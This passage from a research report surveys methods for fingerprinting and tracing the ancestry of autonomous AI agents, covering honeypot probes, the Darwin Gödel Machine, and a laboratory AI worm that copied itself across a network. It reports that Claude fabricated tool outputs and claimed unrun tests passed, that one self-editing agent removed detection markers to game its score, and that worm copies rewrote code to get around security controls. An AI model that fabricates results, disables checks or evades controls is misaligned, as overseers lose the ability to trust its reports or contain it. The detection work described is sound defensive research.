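The harness affects what an agent writes much less than the model does, so Pasquini and colleagues looked for fixed differences in how harnesses run tools. They built another trap that imitates a controller for installing software on many machines, and gave it three kinds of probe.

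The first probe uses the fact that some harnesses hide part of a password or key before the model sees it. The trap's log contains three credentials, which the four harnesses in the test show to the model in different ways:

| Credential in the log | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password in a web address | Whole | Shortened | Whole | Whole |
| Two-part access token | Shortened | Whole | Whole | Whole |
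| Three-part access token | Shortened | Shortened | Whole | Whole |

If an agent logs in with the complete three-part token, its harness is probably OpenCode or Claude Code. If it tries a shortened token, how the token was shortened can identify the harness. Every harness shows at least one credential in full, so the agent can always continue.

The timing probe waits 150 seconds before answering a request. Some harnesses cancel a slow command after a set time, while others leave it running and let the model do something else. The last probe gives the agent several machines to check and records whether the checks arrive together or one after another.

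Before the test, the researchers read the source code of about twenty harnesses to work out what each probe should show. The trap then identified the correct harness in 92% of runs. Its accuracy was 87% for Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, 93% for OpenCode and 96% for Claude Code.

These percentages fit 72 runs, of which 27 used Claude Code. All 27 used Claude Opus 5, which ran on no other harness, so the trap may have detected the model's habits rather than the harness. For the other three harnesses, the result was 40 of 45 runs, or 89%.

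The probes gave a decisive answer in only 44% of runs, and those answers were always right. In most other runs, the evidence was weaker because the trap relied on behavior that the model itself could have caused, for example by setting its own time limit for a command. The probes also depend on default settings, so a software update could change the fingerprint of every agent that installs it.

Websites can identify harnesses too. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) distinguished six web agents by combining details of their network connections with their actions in the browser. Three of the agents ran on the same model, so the differences between them came from their harnesses. *FP-Agent* (2026) found that technical details of the browser were of limited use when several agents shared them. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements were more distinctive, and separated seven agents from one another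 and from people.

### Identifying a model from what it does

Other researchers have tried to identify the model from its actions alone. Trace, unrelated to the two methods of that name in earlier sections, classifies the shell commands an agent runs on a honeypot. Pasquini and colleagues report that it identified the right model family in 98% of sessions, but it had only seven models to choose from, one per family, and all of them attempted the same exercise.

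Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, identified the models behind browser agents with a script that recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and the pauses between them. They tested 14 models on two sets of questions about Wikipedia and two sets of shopping tasks. They measured success with the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier recognizes most of a model's sessions and rarely attributes other models' sessions to it. The best classifier averaged 73% to 79% across the 14 models, depending on the task, which is lower than the paper's headline figure of 96%. Its average was only 27% after 10 recorded events and reached 72% after 100, so it needed a fairly long visit.

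Pauses were the most useful evidence, but they also depend on the computers running the model, so an agent that moved to faster hardware might look like a different model. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test different graphics processors or server locations.

The results also depended heavily on the harness and the task. A classifier trained on one harness did little better than chance on another, though training on both raised the average to between 74% and 81%. Even a new set of questions about the same website could make the classifier fail. On one set of Wikipedia questions, its score for recognising Qwen3.5-27B was 97% when it was trained on that set, but below 2% when it was trained on the other.

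*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie et al., 2026) introduces LIDAR, a method for checking whether a company is supplying the model it advertises. LIDAR gives a coding agent three small repair tasks, each in two versions. In one version of the second task, for example, the first test fails with a temporary error, and LIDAR records whether the agent tries again immediately, looks for the cause or changes the code. The six attempts together produce a fingerprint of 272 numbers.

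In the paper's first version, LIDAR chose correctly among 36 models 95% of the time with one harness and 88% with another. The November revision used 24 models and three harnesses, and LIDAR's accuracy ranged from 91% to 99%. Wang and colleagues had to collect separate reference data for each harness.

Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, also gave agents a task, but examined how the agents recovered from errors. Each agent had to copy an awkward string of characters into a tool's input. Models divide such strings into tokens differently, and some produce input that the tool rejects. The researchers then recorded the order in which the agent tried repairs.

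The sequence of repairs could distinguish models from the same family. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B use the same tokens and often made the same initial error, so the first result alone was no better than guessing. But the smaller model tended to cut the string short and fail again, while the larger one more often corrected the formatting. Including the repairs raised accuracy for the pair to 93%. Across all six models, AgentTrace was right 65% of the time with one string and 96% with 50.

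| Method | Evidence | Models to choose from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shibboleth | Stated names and writing | 15 | 90–92% accuracy |
| Trace | Shell commands | 7 | 98% accuracy |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Actions and pauses on web pages | 14 | 73–79% average F1 |
| LIDAR, first version | Behavior on set coding tasks | 36 | 88–95% accuracy |
| LIDAR, revised version | Behavior on set coding tasks | 24 | 91–99% accuracy |
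| AgentTrace | Repairs after failed tool calls | 6 | 65–96% accuracy |

The table can't show which method is best, because the models and tasks differed. LIDAR and AgentTrace require somebody to give the agent its instructions, which a company under attack can't do. An investigator who has captured a working agent can use both methods in a sealed environment, but only with reference data for the same harness.

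### Models that are not on the list

Nearly all of these figures apply only when the agent's model is one the classifier was trained to recognize. In a real attack it may not be, since companies release new models every few weeks and an attacker may have fine-tuned one privately. A classifier trained to recognize 15 models will label a sixteenth as one of them unless it has a way to reject all 15.

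Shibboleth's text classifier has no such option, so it always chooses a model it already knows. Pasquini and colleagues call it "open-set" because they can add a new model from a few recorded attacks without retraining. Shibboleth can still identify a model the classifier doesn't know if the agent states its name. In a small trial on the internet, it identified an attacker as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek Harness, neither of which was in the main test. The model's name almost certainly came from the agent, so it is only as reliable as the agent's statement.

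Wang and colleagues tested whether the revised version of LIDAR could detect that a model was new. They gave it reference data for 16 models, used four others to train it to reject unknown models, and tested it on four more. It correctly named 71% to 76% of samples from the known models, well below the 91% to 99% it had achieved when every model was in the reference data. It wrongly gave a known name to 12% to 15% of samples from the new models. An older method, LLMmap, did so for at least 90%. The test included only four new models, all from families already represented in LIDAR's data.

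The value of such a result depends on how common unknown models are. With the OpenCode harness, LIDAR correctly named 76% of samples from known models and wrongly named 15% of samples from unknown ones. At those rates, if 80 of 100 captured agents ran known models, it would name about 61 of them correctly and give false names to 3 of the other 20. If only 20 ran known models, it would name about 15 correctly and give false names to 12 of the other 80, so at least 44% of the names it gave would be wrong.

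A stricter threshold reduces false identifications but leaves more agents unidentified. At one strict threshold, LIDAR wrongly named 2.5% of unknown samples and correctly named 59% of known ones, averaged over two harnesses.

### A shared label is not a shared ancestor

Even a correct label such as "DeepSeek in Hermes Agent" identifies only a type of agent. Two agents with the same label could be parent and child, distantly related or unrelated.

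Similar behavior doesn't prove descent either. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 models by how likely each was to choose the actions recorded in 500 attempts at simulated household tasks. Models that were close by this measure also tended to act alike when the researchers ran them. This remained true when the researchers compared each model only with models from other families, so unrelated developers can produce models that behave similarly.

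Chance matches are common when attackers use only a few configurations. Suppose three combinations of model and harness account for 50%, 30% and 20% of attacking agents. The probability that two unrelated sightings have the same combination is

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38

so they match 38% of the time. Among 20 unrelated sightings there are 190 possible pairs, and about 72 of them would match. An analyst who drew a line between every matching pair would produce a large and completely false family.

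A match can still be weak evidence. Suppose responders think, before comparing labels, that there is a 10% chance two sightings are related. Suppose also that related agents always use the same combination. Out of 1,000 pairs, the 100 related ones would all match, and so would 342 of the 900 unrelated ones. A match would raise the probability of a relationship from 10% to about 23%. A match on the rarest combination would raise it to about 36%, because only 20% of unrelated agents use that combination.

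Labeling errors make both matches and mismatches less informative. If a trap identified the model correctly 91% of the time and the harness 92% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get both right in about 84% of sightings. It would correctly label both of two sightings of the same unchanged agent only about 70% of the time.

A real change of label is also ambiguous. If a trap showed that the second of the two agents caught five weeks apart ran a newer model, that would help explain why it got further into the network, but it wouldn't show who installed the model. Conversely, an agent could rewrite its own instructions many times without changing its label.

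### Evidence that could link individual agents

To link two agents, investigators need a trait that unrelated agents are unlikely to share. One candidate is the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) treats identifying a chatbot's model as a separate problem from detecting that two chatbots have exactly the same system prompt. A shared private prompt would be much better evidence of a link than a shared model, but many people could be using a prompt from a public forum. The paper's method is also for chatbots that investigators can talk to.

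Network records are easier to obtain. The decoy websites in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) logged each visitor's internet address and how its software set up an encrypted connection. The connection details mostly reflect the software, so they have the same weakness as a harness label. An address is more specific, but attackers can change it quickly. Trend Micro, a security company, describes a botnet whose operator kept the instructions for running it in a 5 KB file. If defenders took down the botnet's server, an AI agent could use the file to rebuild everything on a new one within minutes. The operator could also send the file to someone else, so two servers with the same setup might have different owners.

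Matching accounts and private data are harder to explain by chance. As with the keys in LLM-enabled malware, a shared account suggests that the agents have the same operator, unless somebody stole the account. If investigators capture a disk, they can also compare the agents' prompts and memory files. A memory file that describes an earlier victim's network would connect the agent to the attack on that victim, even if its model and harness had changed.

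Defenders could also create such evidence deliberately. A honeypot could give each visitor a different false password and record who received it. If an agent later tried one of these passwords at another honeypot, it must have got the password, directly or indirectly, from the visitor who received it. This would work whatever model or harness the agent used, provided the honeypots' owners shared their records. Criminals sell stolen passwords, though, so the password alone would not show that the agent was a copy of that visitor. A copy would be more likely if the agent also repeated a private note or an unusual mistake from that visitor, since a buyer would normally receive only the password.

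## The Darwin Gödel Machine and a laboratory AI worm: two populations with known ancestry

Two laboratory experiments recorded which agent came from which, information that investigators lack for captured agents. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents rewrote their own harnesses and became better at programming. In an experiment with an AI worm, agents copied themselves across a network but rarely changed their own code. Nobody retrained the models in either experiment, so any improvement had to come from outside the models.

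### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for AI agents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with programming tests. Their system starts with one agent and repeats four steps:

1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from an archive. Agents with high scores and few children have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
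2. **Edit the code.** The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its code to produce a child.
3. **Test the child.** The child attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well.
4. **Update the archive.** The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The agents could change their tools and the way they worked, but not the rule for choosing parents. The researchers had written that rule, so humans controlled selection even though the agents wrote the edits.

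The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Each run produced 80 more agents. The researchers used the benchmarks SWE-bench, which consists of problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot, which has shorter exercises in several programming languages.

On SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the run, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Part of the gain on the 50 tasks probably came from luck or from adapting to them. An investigator who picked the most impressive of many captured agents would overestimate its ability in the same way.

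### Runs with parts removed

Zhang and colleagues also ran reduced versions of the system to find out which parts mattered.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the first agent made all the edits, the system still achieved more than half of the full gain on both benchmarks. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on better agents making better edits, though the rest may have. Three complete runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gap between 38.0% and 28.0%.

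In the complete system, 51.3% of children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made all the edits. This difference is more direct evidence that the agents became better at changing themselves.

Even 51.3% is low for a population without an archive. If every agent replaced itself with its edited child, only about 4% of lineages would still have a working editor after five edits. Outside the laboratory, older copies that keep running could serve as an archive, since a failed edit would destroy only one copy.

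### The shape of the family tree

The tree for the SWE-bench run was uneven, and one agent, number 24, had many successful descendants. Its parent's editing tool could change a file only by overwriting all of it, while number 24 could replace a single passage. The edit that produced number 24 also included tests for the new tool. This edit looks like ordinary software development, and a human programmer could easily have written it.

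The line leading to the best agent included two agents that scored lower than their parents. If an investigator had captured only one of these two agents and its parent, the line would have seemed to be getting worse.

Some of the branching came from the rule for choosing parents, which favoured agents with few children. Statistical tests on tree shape would have to account for this rule. The agents also tried different ways of building the same feature, such as a more precise editing tool. An analyst could mistake two separate inventions for one inherited feature, especially since the same model wrote both.

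Zhang and colleagues said they would publish the full archive, including every edit. Every agent's parent is known, so researchers could use the archive to test lineage methods such as iLINE on agents that edited themselves.

### Moving the improved harness to other models

Zhang and colleagues ran the first and best harnesses with other models to test whether the improvements depended on one model. The first row for each benchmark shows the model that attempted the tasks during the original run.

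| Benchmark | Model | First harness | Best harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The SWE-bench harness helped all three models. The researchers drew the same conclusion for Polyglot, but the two new models gained only 1.3 and 1.2 percentage points there, which is weak evidence that the improvement carries over.

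The Polyglot run was also an unusual kind of self-improvement, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited the harness and o3-mini used it to attempt the tasks. With the first harness, Claude did much better than o3-mini on these tasks, so a stronger model was in effect writing a harness for a weaker one.

Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would alone have raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 32.0%, slightly more than the whole run of self-editing did. An outsider who saw only the scores before and after could not tell whether the model or the harness had changed. An investigator with both harnesses and access to both models could separate their effects by testing all four combinations, as in the table.

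The improved harnesses also raised scores on the other benchmark. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. The agent from the Polyglot run scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, a gain of only 4.5 points.

### Gaming the score

A higher score does not always mean a better agent. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to stop agents from inventing tool results. In very long conversations, Claude sometimes wrote a command and its supposed output as plain text without running the command. In one case, it reported that all the tests had passed when it had not run any.

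To detect this, the researchers' code added markers to the record whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the agent had imitated a tool result. The maximum score was 2.

Agent 114 reached the maximum score after only two edits in its line. It had removed the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the detector found nothing even though the agent still invented results. Agent 96 partly solved the problem without removing this code and scored 1.67.

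Agent 114 would look like a clear case of self-improvement to anyone who had only its ancestry and score. The agents in this experiment could not see the scoring code, and the researchers found that agents gamed the scoring more often when they could see it. Investigators who compare two captured agents should therefore use tests that neither agent could have seen or altered.

### How well a score predicts descendants

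The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores, on the assumption that agents that program well will also edit themselves well. Wang, Piękos and colleagues tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026) by correlating agents' scores with the best score among their descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.285 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.383 on Polyglot. For SICA, another self-editing agent, the correlations were 0.444 and 0.274, respectively. At a correlation of 0.285, agents' scores accounted for only about 8% of the variation in their descendants' best scores.

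These figures are approximate. Testing an agent on only a few tasks gives a noisy score, which weakens the correlation. But agents with high scores had more chances to produce children, so their best descendant was likely to score higher even if their edits were no better.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead scores an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. The score is the number of tasks the clade has passed divided by the number it has attempted. Suppose agent A passes 4 of 10 tasks and its two children pass 6 of 10 and 14 of 20. The clade has passed 24 of 40, or 60%. Agent B passes 5 of 10 but its only child passes 3 of 10, so its clade scores 40%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would rate B above A because B's individual score is higher, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose A as the next parent.

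The clade score correlated with the best descendant's score at 0.778 on SWE-bench and 0.626 on Polyglot. To avoid circularity, Wang and colleagues left out the branch that contained the best descendant. The comparison still favours the clade score, because that score uses results from other descendants that did not exist when the parent was first tested. An investigator could calculate the clade score only after capturing several members of a family and working out how they were related.

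In a rerun with newer models and the same first agent, the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 56.7% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, and SICA 50.0%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved only two more tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it used less than half as much computing time.

A longer run on all 500 tasks raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On unseen tasks from another benchmark, the score rose less, from 34.8% to 40.1%. This smaller gain is better evidence of a real improvement because those tasks had not guided the edits.

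Because the correlations are weak, investigators can't assume that the most capable of several captured agents is the ancestor of later ones. A mediocre agent may have contained the useful edit that its descendants built on, as lower-scoring agents did in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

### Newer self-editing agents

Self-editing agents became a busy research area in 2026. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) surveys 31 works on harness engineering and self-evolving agents from 2025 and 2026. Some newer systems let agents change parts that researchers had kept fixed. In *Hyperagents* (2026), agents can also edit the procedure that proposes improvements, whereas people wrote that procedure for the Darwin Gödel Machine. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), the Red Queen Gödel Machine develops a reviewing agent together with the programming agent. If the reviewer changes,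 its ratings from different times may not be comparable.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while working on a task. Two sightings of such an agent could show different harness code even if nobody had copied or re-released it in between. A tree that listed the sightings as separate variants would wrongly show changes within one agent as descent.

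Scores have also risen. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the system in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) solved 78.3% of the same 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.3% of Polyglot. That system ran on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from April 2026, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 56.7% with GPT-5 mini. The difference may come from the model as well as the method of self-editing.

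### A worm that copied itself for seven generations

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm whose agents plan a separate attack on each machine. The researchers released it in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The worm used an unaltered open-weight model from 2025 that was small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU).

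The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the worm copied itself to 20.4 machines over 5.1 generations. It reached a seventh generation in two runs. Every machine had at least one known weakness and no active defences, so the worm would probably spread less easily through a real company's network.

The copies inherited or shared several things:

- **The harness.** Each copy received the worm's code. The researchers had written special tools for the copying, because the model often made mistakes when it tried to install the software itself.
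- **The model.** A copy on a machine with a GPU could run the model there, while other copies sent their questions to those machines. In the main experiments, all the copies used a shared pool of GPUs. In a separate test, the worm managed to set up the model on a new machine in 68.8% of 32 attempts.
- **Targets.** A new copy learned from its parent which machines were still available to attack.
- **Passwords.** Any copy could use passwords that another had found, even if the two were only distantly related.

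Password sharing is a form of horizontal transfer, and it would weaken the honeypot that gives each visitor a different false password. Once one copy took a password, any other copy could try it elsewhere. The shared password would be evidence that both copies belonged to the same population, but not that either was the other's parent.

A copy can also run on a different model from its parent. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) points out that a capable system might use a substitute or distilled model to make copying easier. The harness and notes would then have a continuous lineage, but the weights would not. A weaker substitute might also make the new generation less capable than its parent.

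### Did the worm learn or only collect information?

As the worm spread, most of the changes were to the information it carried. Passwords from one machine could give access to another, and notes about failed attempts helped a copy avoid repeating them. Such notes are part of an agent's memory, so they change its agent files. But a password for one company's server is useless at another company, and the copy that holds it is no better at finding passwords in general.

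The worm could also look up public information about security flaws. It succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts against three machines whose flaws had become public after the model's training data ended. A copy could therefore gain a new ability simply because someone had published new information.

More copies also meant more attempts. The model chose its actions partly at random, so one copy might succeed where another had failed. Individual attempts to take control of a machine succeeded 44% of the time. If attempts on the same machine were independent, at least one of three would succeed about 82% of the time, even without any improvement in the copies. Real attempts are not fully independent because some machines are harder to attack than others.

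Differences between machines could also make later copies of the worm seem less capable. The worm spread more slowly towards the end of each run, when mostly difficult machines were left, so its success rate could fall even if later copies were just as capable as earlier ones.

Guan and colleagues had not told the worm to improve itself, but on several occasions copies rewrote their own code after failed attempts or to get around local security controls. If a copy passed such a rewrite to its children and they then performed better, this would meet the definition of self-improvement. A rewrite that solved a problem on only one machine might be useless or harmful elsewhere.

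To test whether a late copy had improved, researchers could run it and the original worm on a new network. Both would use the same model, start without saved passwords or target lists, and have access to the same public information. If they did equally well over many runs, the worm had probably gained information without becoming more capable. If the late copy did better, the researchers could test its code and remaining notes separately.

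The researchers checked each infected machine from outside rather than relying on the worm's own logs alone, because a copy that could rewrite its code could also change what it recorded. Investigators who find a log on a captured disk should be similarly cautious, especially if it is their only evidence of the agent's ancestry.

### Copies on household devices

The worm in the Toronto-led experiment needed a powerful GPU, but in Zhou and Freeman's tests for cheap household devices, a 9-billion-parameter model could get a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. GLM-5.2 passed simplified tests from which Anthropic had removed some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). The results concern whether a model can make a working copy, so they do not show how a population would change over many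 generations.

Copies on different devices would probably need different settings, and an agent might also have to compress its weights to fit into a smaller memory. Two copies of the same parent could differ considerably, while unrelated agents on the same kind of television box might have nearly identical settings. Investigators would need to discount these effects of the device before building a tree, just as Cozzi discounted library code in botnets.

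### What an outsider would see

An investigator who captured only a few members would face different problems with each population.

| Evidence | Darwin Gödel Machine | AI worm |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Same rented model during self-editing | Same public model throughout |
| Harness | Edits build up along each line | Mostly identical, with occasional rewrites |
| Notes | Results of programming tests | Targets, passwords and failed attempts |
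| Best evidence of ancestry | Edits shared by only some agents | Records of which machine started each copy |
| Likely mistake | Treating a reinvented feature as inherited | Treating new information as new ability |

Code comparison should work fairly well for the Darwin Gödel Machine, because a child normally keeps its parent's earlier edits. It would work badly for the worm, because the worm's copies might have identical harnesses. Comparing the copies' attack commands would be no more useful for tracing ancestry, because the model wrote them separately for each machine, like the code MalTerminal requested.

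Target lists might help put the worm's copies in order. If two copies' lists covered the same network, the copy that started with fewer remaining targets was probably launched later. But different parents could launch two copies at about the same time with the same list.

Missing members are a problem for both populations. If each agent after the first has one parent, a population of n agents has n − 1 parent-child links among n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 possible pairs. The chance that two agents picked at random are parent and child is therefore 2 ÷ n, which is about 5% for the 42 agents in the SWE-bench archive, including the first, and about 9% for a typical run of the worm.

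The chance is much lower in a larger population. If a worm on household devices doubled in number every five days, one copy would become 128 in five weeks, the time between the two sightings in the earlier example. Two copies picked at random from those 128 would have a 1.6% chance of being parent and child.

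## Telling self-improvement from human re-release

Unlike the researchers behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, investigators with a captured agent have no record of who made each edit. Even if they have correctly worked out which version came from which, they still have to infer what caused the changes. The four possible causes should leave somewhat different evidence:

| Evidence | Copying errors | Human re-release | Selection | Agents' own edits |
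|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree shape | No branch consistently does better | Many branches from published code, or one line of releases | A few branches have most of the descendants | Edits build up along each line, with many dead ends |
| Timing | Changes appear whenever agents copy themselves | New variants appear in batches | The mix of variants shifts after a change in defences | Changes often follow failed tasks |
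| Public releases | No link | Variants often follow a new model or harness | No link needed | Edits continue when nothing new has come out |
| Performance on the same tests | Unchanged or worse | Better, worse or unchanged | The average changes but individual agents do not | Better, if the edits are improvements |

These are only tendencies, and several causes can act at once. For example, a burst of new variants just after an open-weight model is released suggests that people are updating their agents, but the agents could also have downloaded the model themselves. Edits that continue for months without a relevant model release fit self-editing better, though developers also work between releases.

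Irregular timing alone is also poor evidence that a person is in control. Li treated irregular posting on Moltbook as a sign of human influence, but *Form Without Function* (2026) examined 100 of the site's most active agents and found that 99 had irregular timing and were clearly automated. Their median gap between actions was under four minutes, and one agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Li measured only posts and *Form Without Function* included comments.

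### Measuring a lopsided tree

If some variants spread better than others, they should have more descendants, which makes the tree lopsided. Biologists call this imbalance, and according to *A new resolution function to evaluate tree shape statistics*, it can support the hypothesis that some species are more likely than others to split into new ones.

One common measure, the Sackin index, adds up the number of branching points between each leaf and the root. Another, the Colless index, compares the number of leaves on the two sides of every branching point.

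Suppose investigators capture eight agents. In a perfectly balanced tree, every leaf is three branching points from the root, so the Sackin index is 24. In a ladder-shaped tree, where one leaf splits off at a time, it is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 7 = 35. If all lines are equally likely to branch, the expected index for n leaves is

2n × (1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n)

or about 27.5 for eight leaves. A much higher value suggests that some lines branch more than others.

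However, one developer can produce the most lopsided tree possible without any selection. If the developer bases each release on the one before and investigators capture one copy of each, the tree will be a ladder. An agent that keeps editing itself and replacing its old version would produce the same ladder, so imbalance cannot distinguish self-improvement from human re-release. Published source code, such as Mirai's, instead produces many branches from a single point.

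Disease researchers face a similar problem with super-spreaders, people who infect unusually many others. *Phylogenetic tree shapes resolve disease transmission patterns* points out that a super-spreader does not pass any advantage on to later infections. Likewise, an agent that has many descendants only because its owner's account had more credit does not pass any advantage on to them.

The formula above assumes that investigators captured all the agents at the same time. *Measuring Asymmetry in Time-Stamped Phylogenies* develops a different comparison for samples from different dates. Investigators are also likely to have only a handful of related agents, far fewer than the hundreds of sequences that *Phylogenetic Properties of RNA Viruses* recommends using.

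### How selection changed simulated trees

Researchers can use simulations to test whether selection leaves a recognisable mark on a phylogenetic tree, because they control the selection and know the true ancestry. Moreno, Rodriguez-Papa and Dolson (2024) used three simulations to test this in *Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure*.

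The simplest had 32,768 digital organisms, each with a single number for its fitness. To fill each place in the next generation, the program picked organisms at random and copied the fittest. It normally picked two, or four for strong selection. For what the researchers called weak selection, it picked one, which amounts to no selection because that organism had no rival. They ran each version 50 times for 262,144 generations.

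Both weaker and stronger selection made the trees more balanced. An investigator who found an unusually balanced tree would therefore not know which had produced it.

A second measure, evolutionary distinctiveness, was more informative. It is high when a tree's members have long separate histories. It rose under weak selection and fell under strong selection. But it also rose when the researchers divided the population among 1,024 islands and organisms competed only within their own island. Separate company networks might divide agents similarly, so the agents' tree could suggest weak selection even if competition within each network was intense.

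The second simulation, Avida, is closer to a population of AI agents because its organisms are small programs that copy themselves. Their success depends on how well they copy themselves, not on a number set by the researchers. Strong selection had no significant effect on any of the four measures of tree shape in Avida. The researchers changed selection only indirectly, by altering which programs died or were replaced, so the change may have been too small to detect.

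The results also depended on what counted as one member of the tree. When the researchers treated identical Avida programs as a single member instead of tracking each copy, some effects reversed. Malware analysts have made both choices. MalTree gave every file its own leaf, while Ul Haq and colleagues combined files that contained the same version. Two analysts who chose differently could draw opposite conclusions about selection from the same captured agents.

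Errors in reconstructing trees also tended to make them look more balanced than they were, but hardly affected distinctiveness. The researchers reconstructed their trees from random marks that each organism had inherited. Wild agents carry no such marks, so their trees would probably contain more errors. The researchers concluded that there was no simple way to tell the influences apart. They also called for better methods of comparing trees that differ in population size, age and the share of the population sampled, all of which would be uncertain for wild agents.

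### Functional and neutral changes

Biologists also look for selection by comparing functional changes with neutral ones. The drift baseline for macro viruses is based on the same test. If a gene has more protein-altering mutations than expected from the neutral ones, selection has probably favoured some of the protein-altering mutations. *The evolutionary dynamics of endemic human coronaviruses* measured both the shape of the viruses' trees and the rate of protein-altering mutations.

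An investigator could do something similar with an agent's prompt. Suppose tests show that 400 words of a 1,000-word prompt have no effect on the agent's behavior, and 20 of those words (5%) have changed in a later version. At that rate, copying errors alone should have changed about 30 of the other 600 words. If only 5 have changed, selection has probably removed the damaged copies, as it did with damage outside NPAD's unused code. If 120 have changed, copying errors are not the main cause.

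This second result could come from selection or from deliberate editing by a person or an agent. The test can also miss deliberate changes. A language model that rewrites a whole prompt will probably reword the unimportant passages too, which raises the baseline and makes the useful edits look like drift.

Another approach is to measure how well the descendants of a changed version do. Moreno, Hasanzadeh Fard and colleagues (2025), in *Extending a Phylogeny-based Method for Detecting Signatures of Multi-level Selection*, tested this in simulated epidemics. The virus could gain a mutation that helped it grow inside a patient but made it spread less well between patients. Each time the mutation arose, they recorded how many descendants it had and how long that group lasted, then ranked the group against others that had started with neutral mutations.

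With 200,000 simulated people, the method detected that the mutation hindered spread in all five runs when the effect was twofold, but in only two of ten runs when it was smaller. With 1.2 million people, it detected a 1.3-fold effect in all five runs but never a 1.1-fold effect. An edit that made an agent spread 10% better could matter a lot over many generations, but this method would probably miss it.

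The method also gave many false alarms until the researchers compared only groups that had started in the same month. Groups from different months have had different amounts of time to grow and have faced different conditions. Investigators would need to make the same adjustment for agents, since an edit from January has had longer to spread than one from June.

A separate test looked for mutations that arose more often than neutral ones. It detected every mutation that increased growth inside the patient by a factor of 1.3 or more, with no false alarms. The test would be less reliable for self-editing agents because their changes are not random. If the model that writes the edits tends to add a certain kind of error message, that message will appear independently in many lineages even if it is useless.

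Moreno and colleagues call the evidence from their method circumstantial and suggest following it with knockout experiments, in which researchers disable a mutation and see what changes. This is much easier with an agent than with a virus, because investigators can undo one edit, leave everything else alone, and run the agent again.

### Swapping the files and the model

The same idea can separate a better agent from a better model. Suppose investigators have two versions of an agent, and the later one has both new agent files and a new model. They run all four combinations on the same tasks and get these invented success rates:

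| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old files | 20% | 38% |
| New files | 22% | 41% |

The later version is 21 percentage points better than the earlier one. The new model adds 18 points with the old files and 19 with the new ones. The new files add only 2 or 3 points, depending on the model. On average, the model accounts for 18.5 of the 21 points, or about 88%. If the agent wrote the new files but a company trained the model, most of the improvement came from the company.

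The small contribution from the files might not be real. The investigators would need about 6,500 attempts for each combination to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 22%. Using the same tasks every time helps, because some tasks are much harder than others. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), differences between programming tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for the model and 0.3% for the harness. If tasks mattered as much here, repeating them would reduce the number of attempts needed to about 4,400 for each combination.

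Real tests show that the files can matter more than the model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, gave agents 87 tasks with and without skills, the reusable instruction files described earlier. These results all come from the same harness, OpenHands:

| | MiniMax M2.7 | MiniMax M3 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
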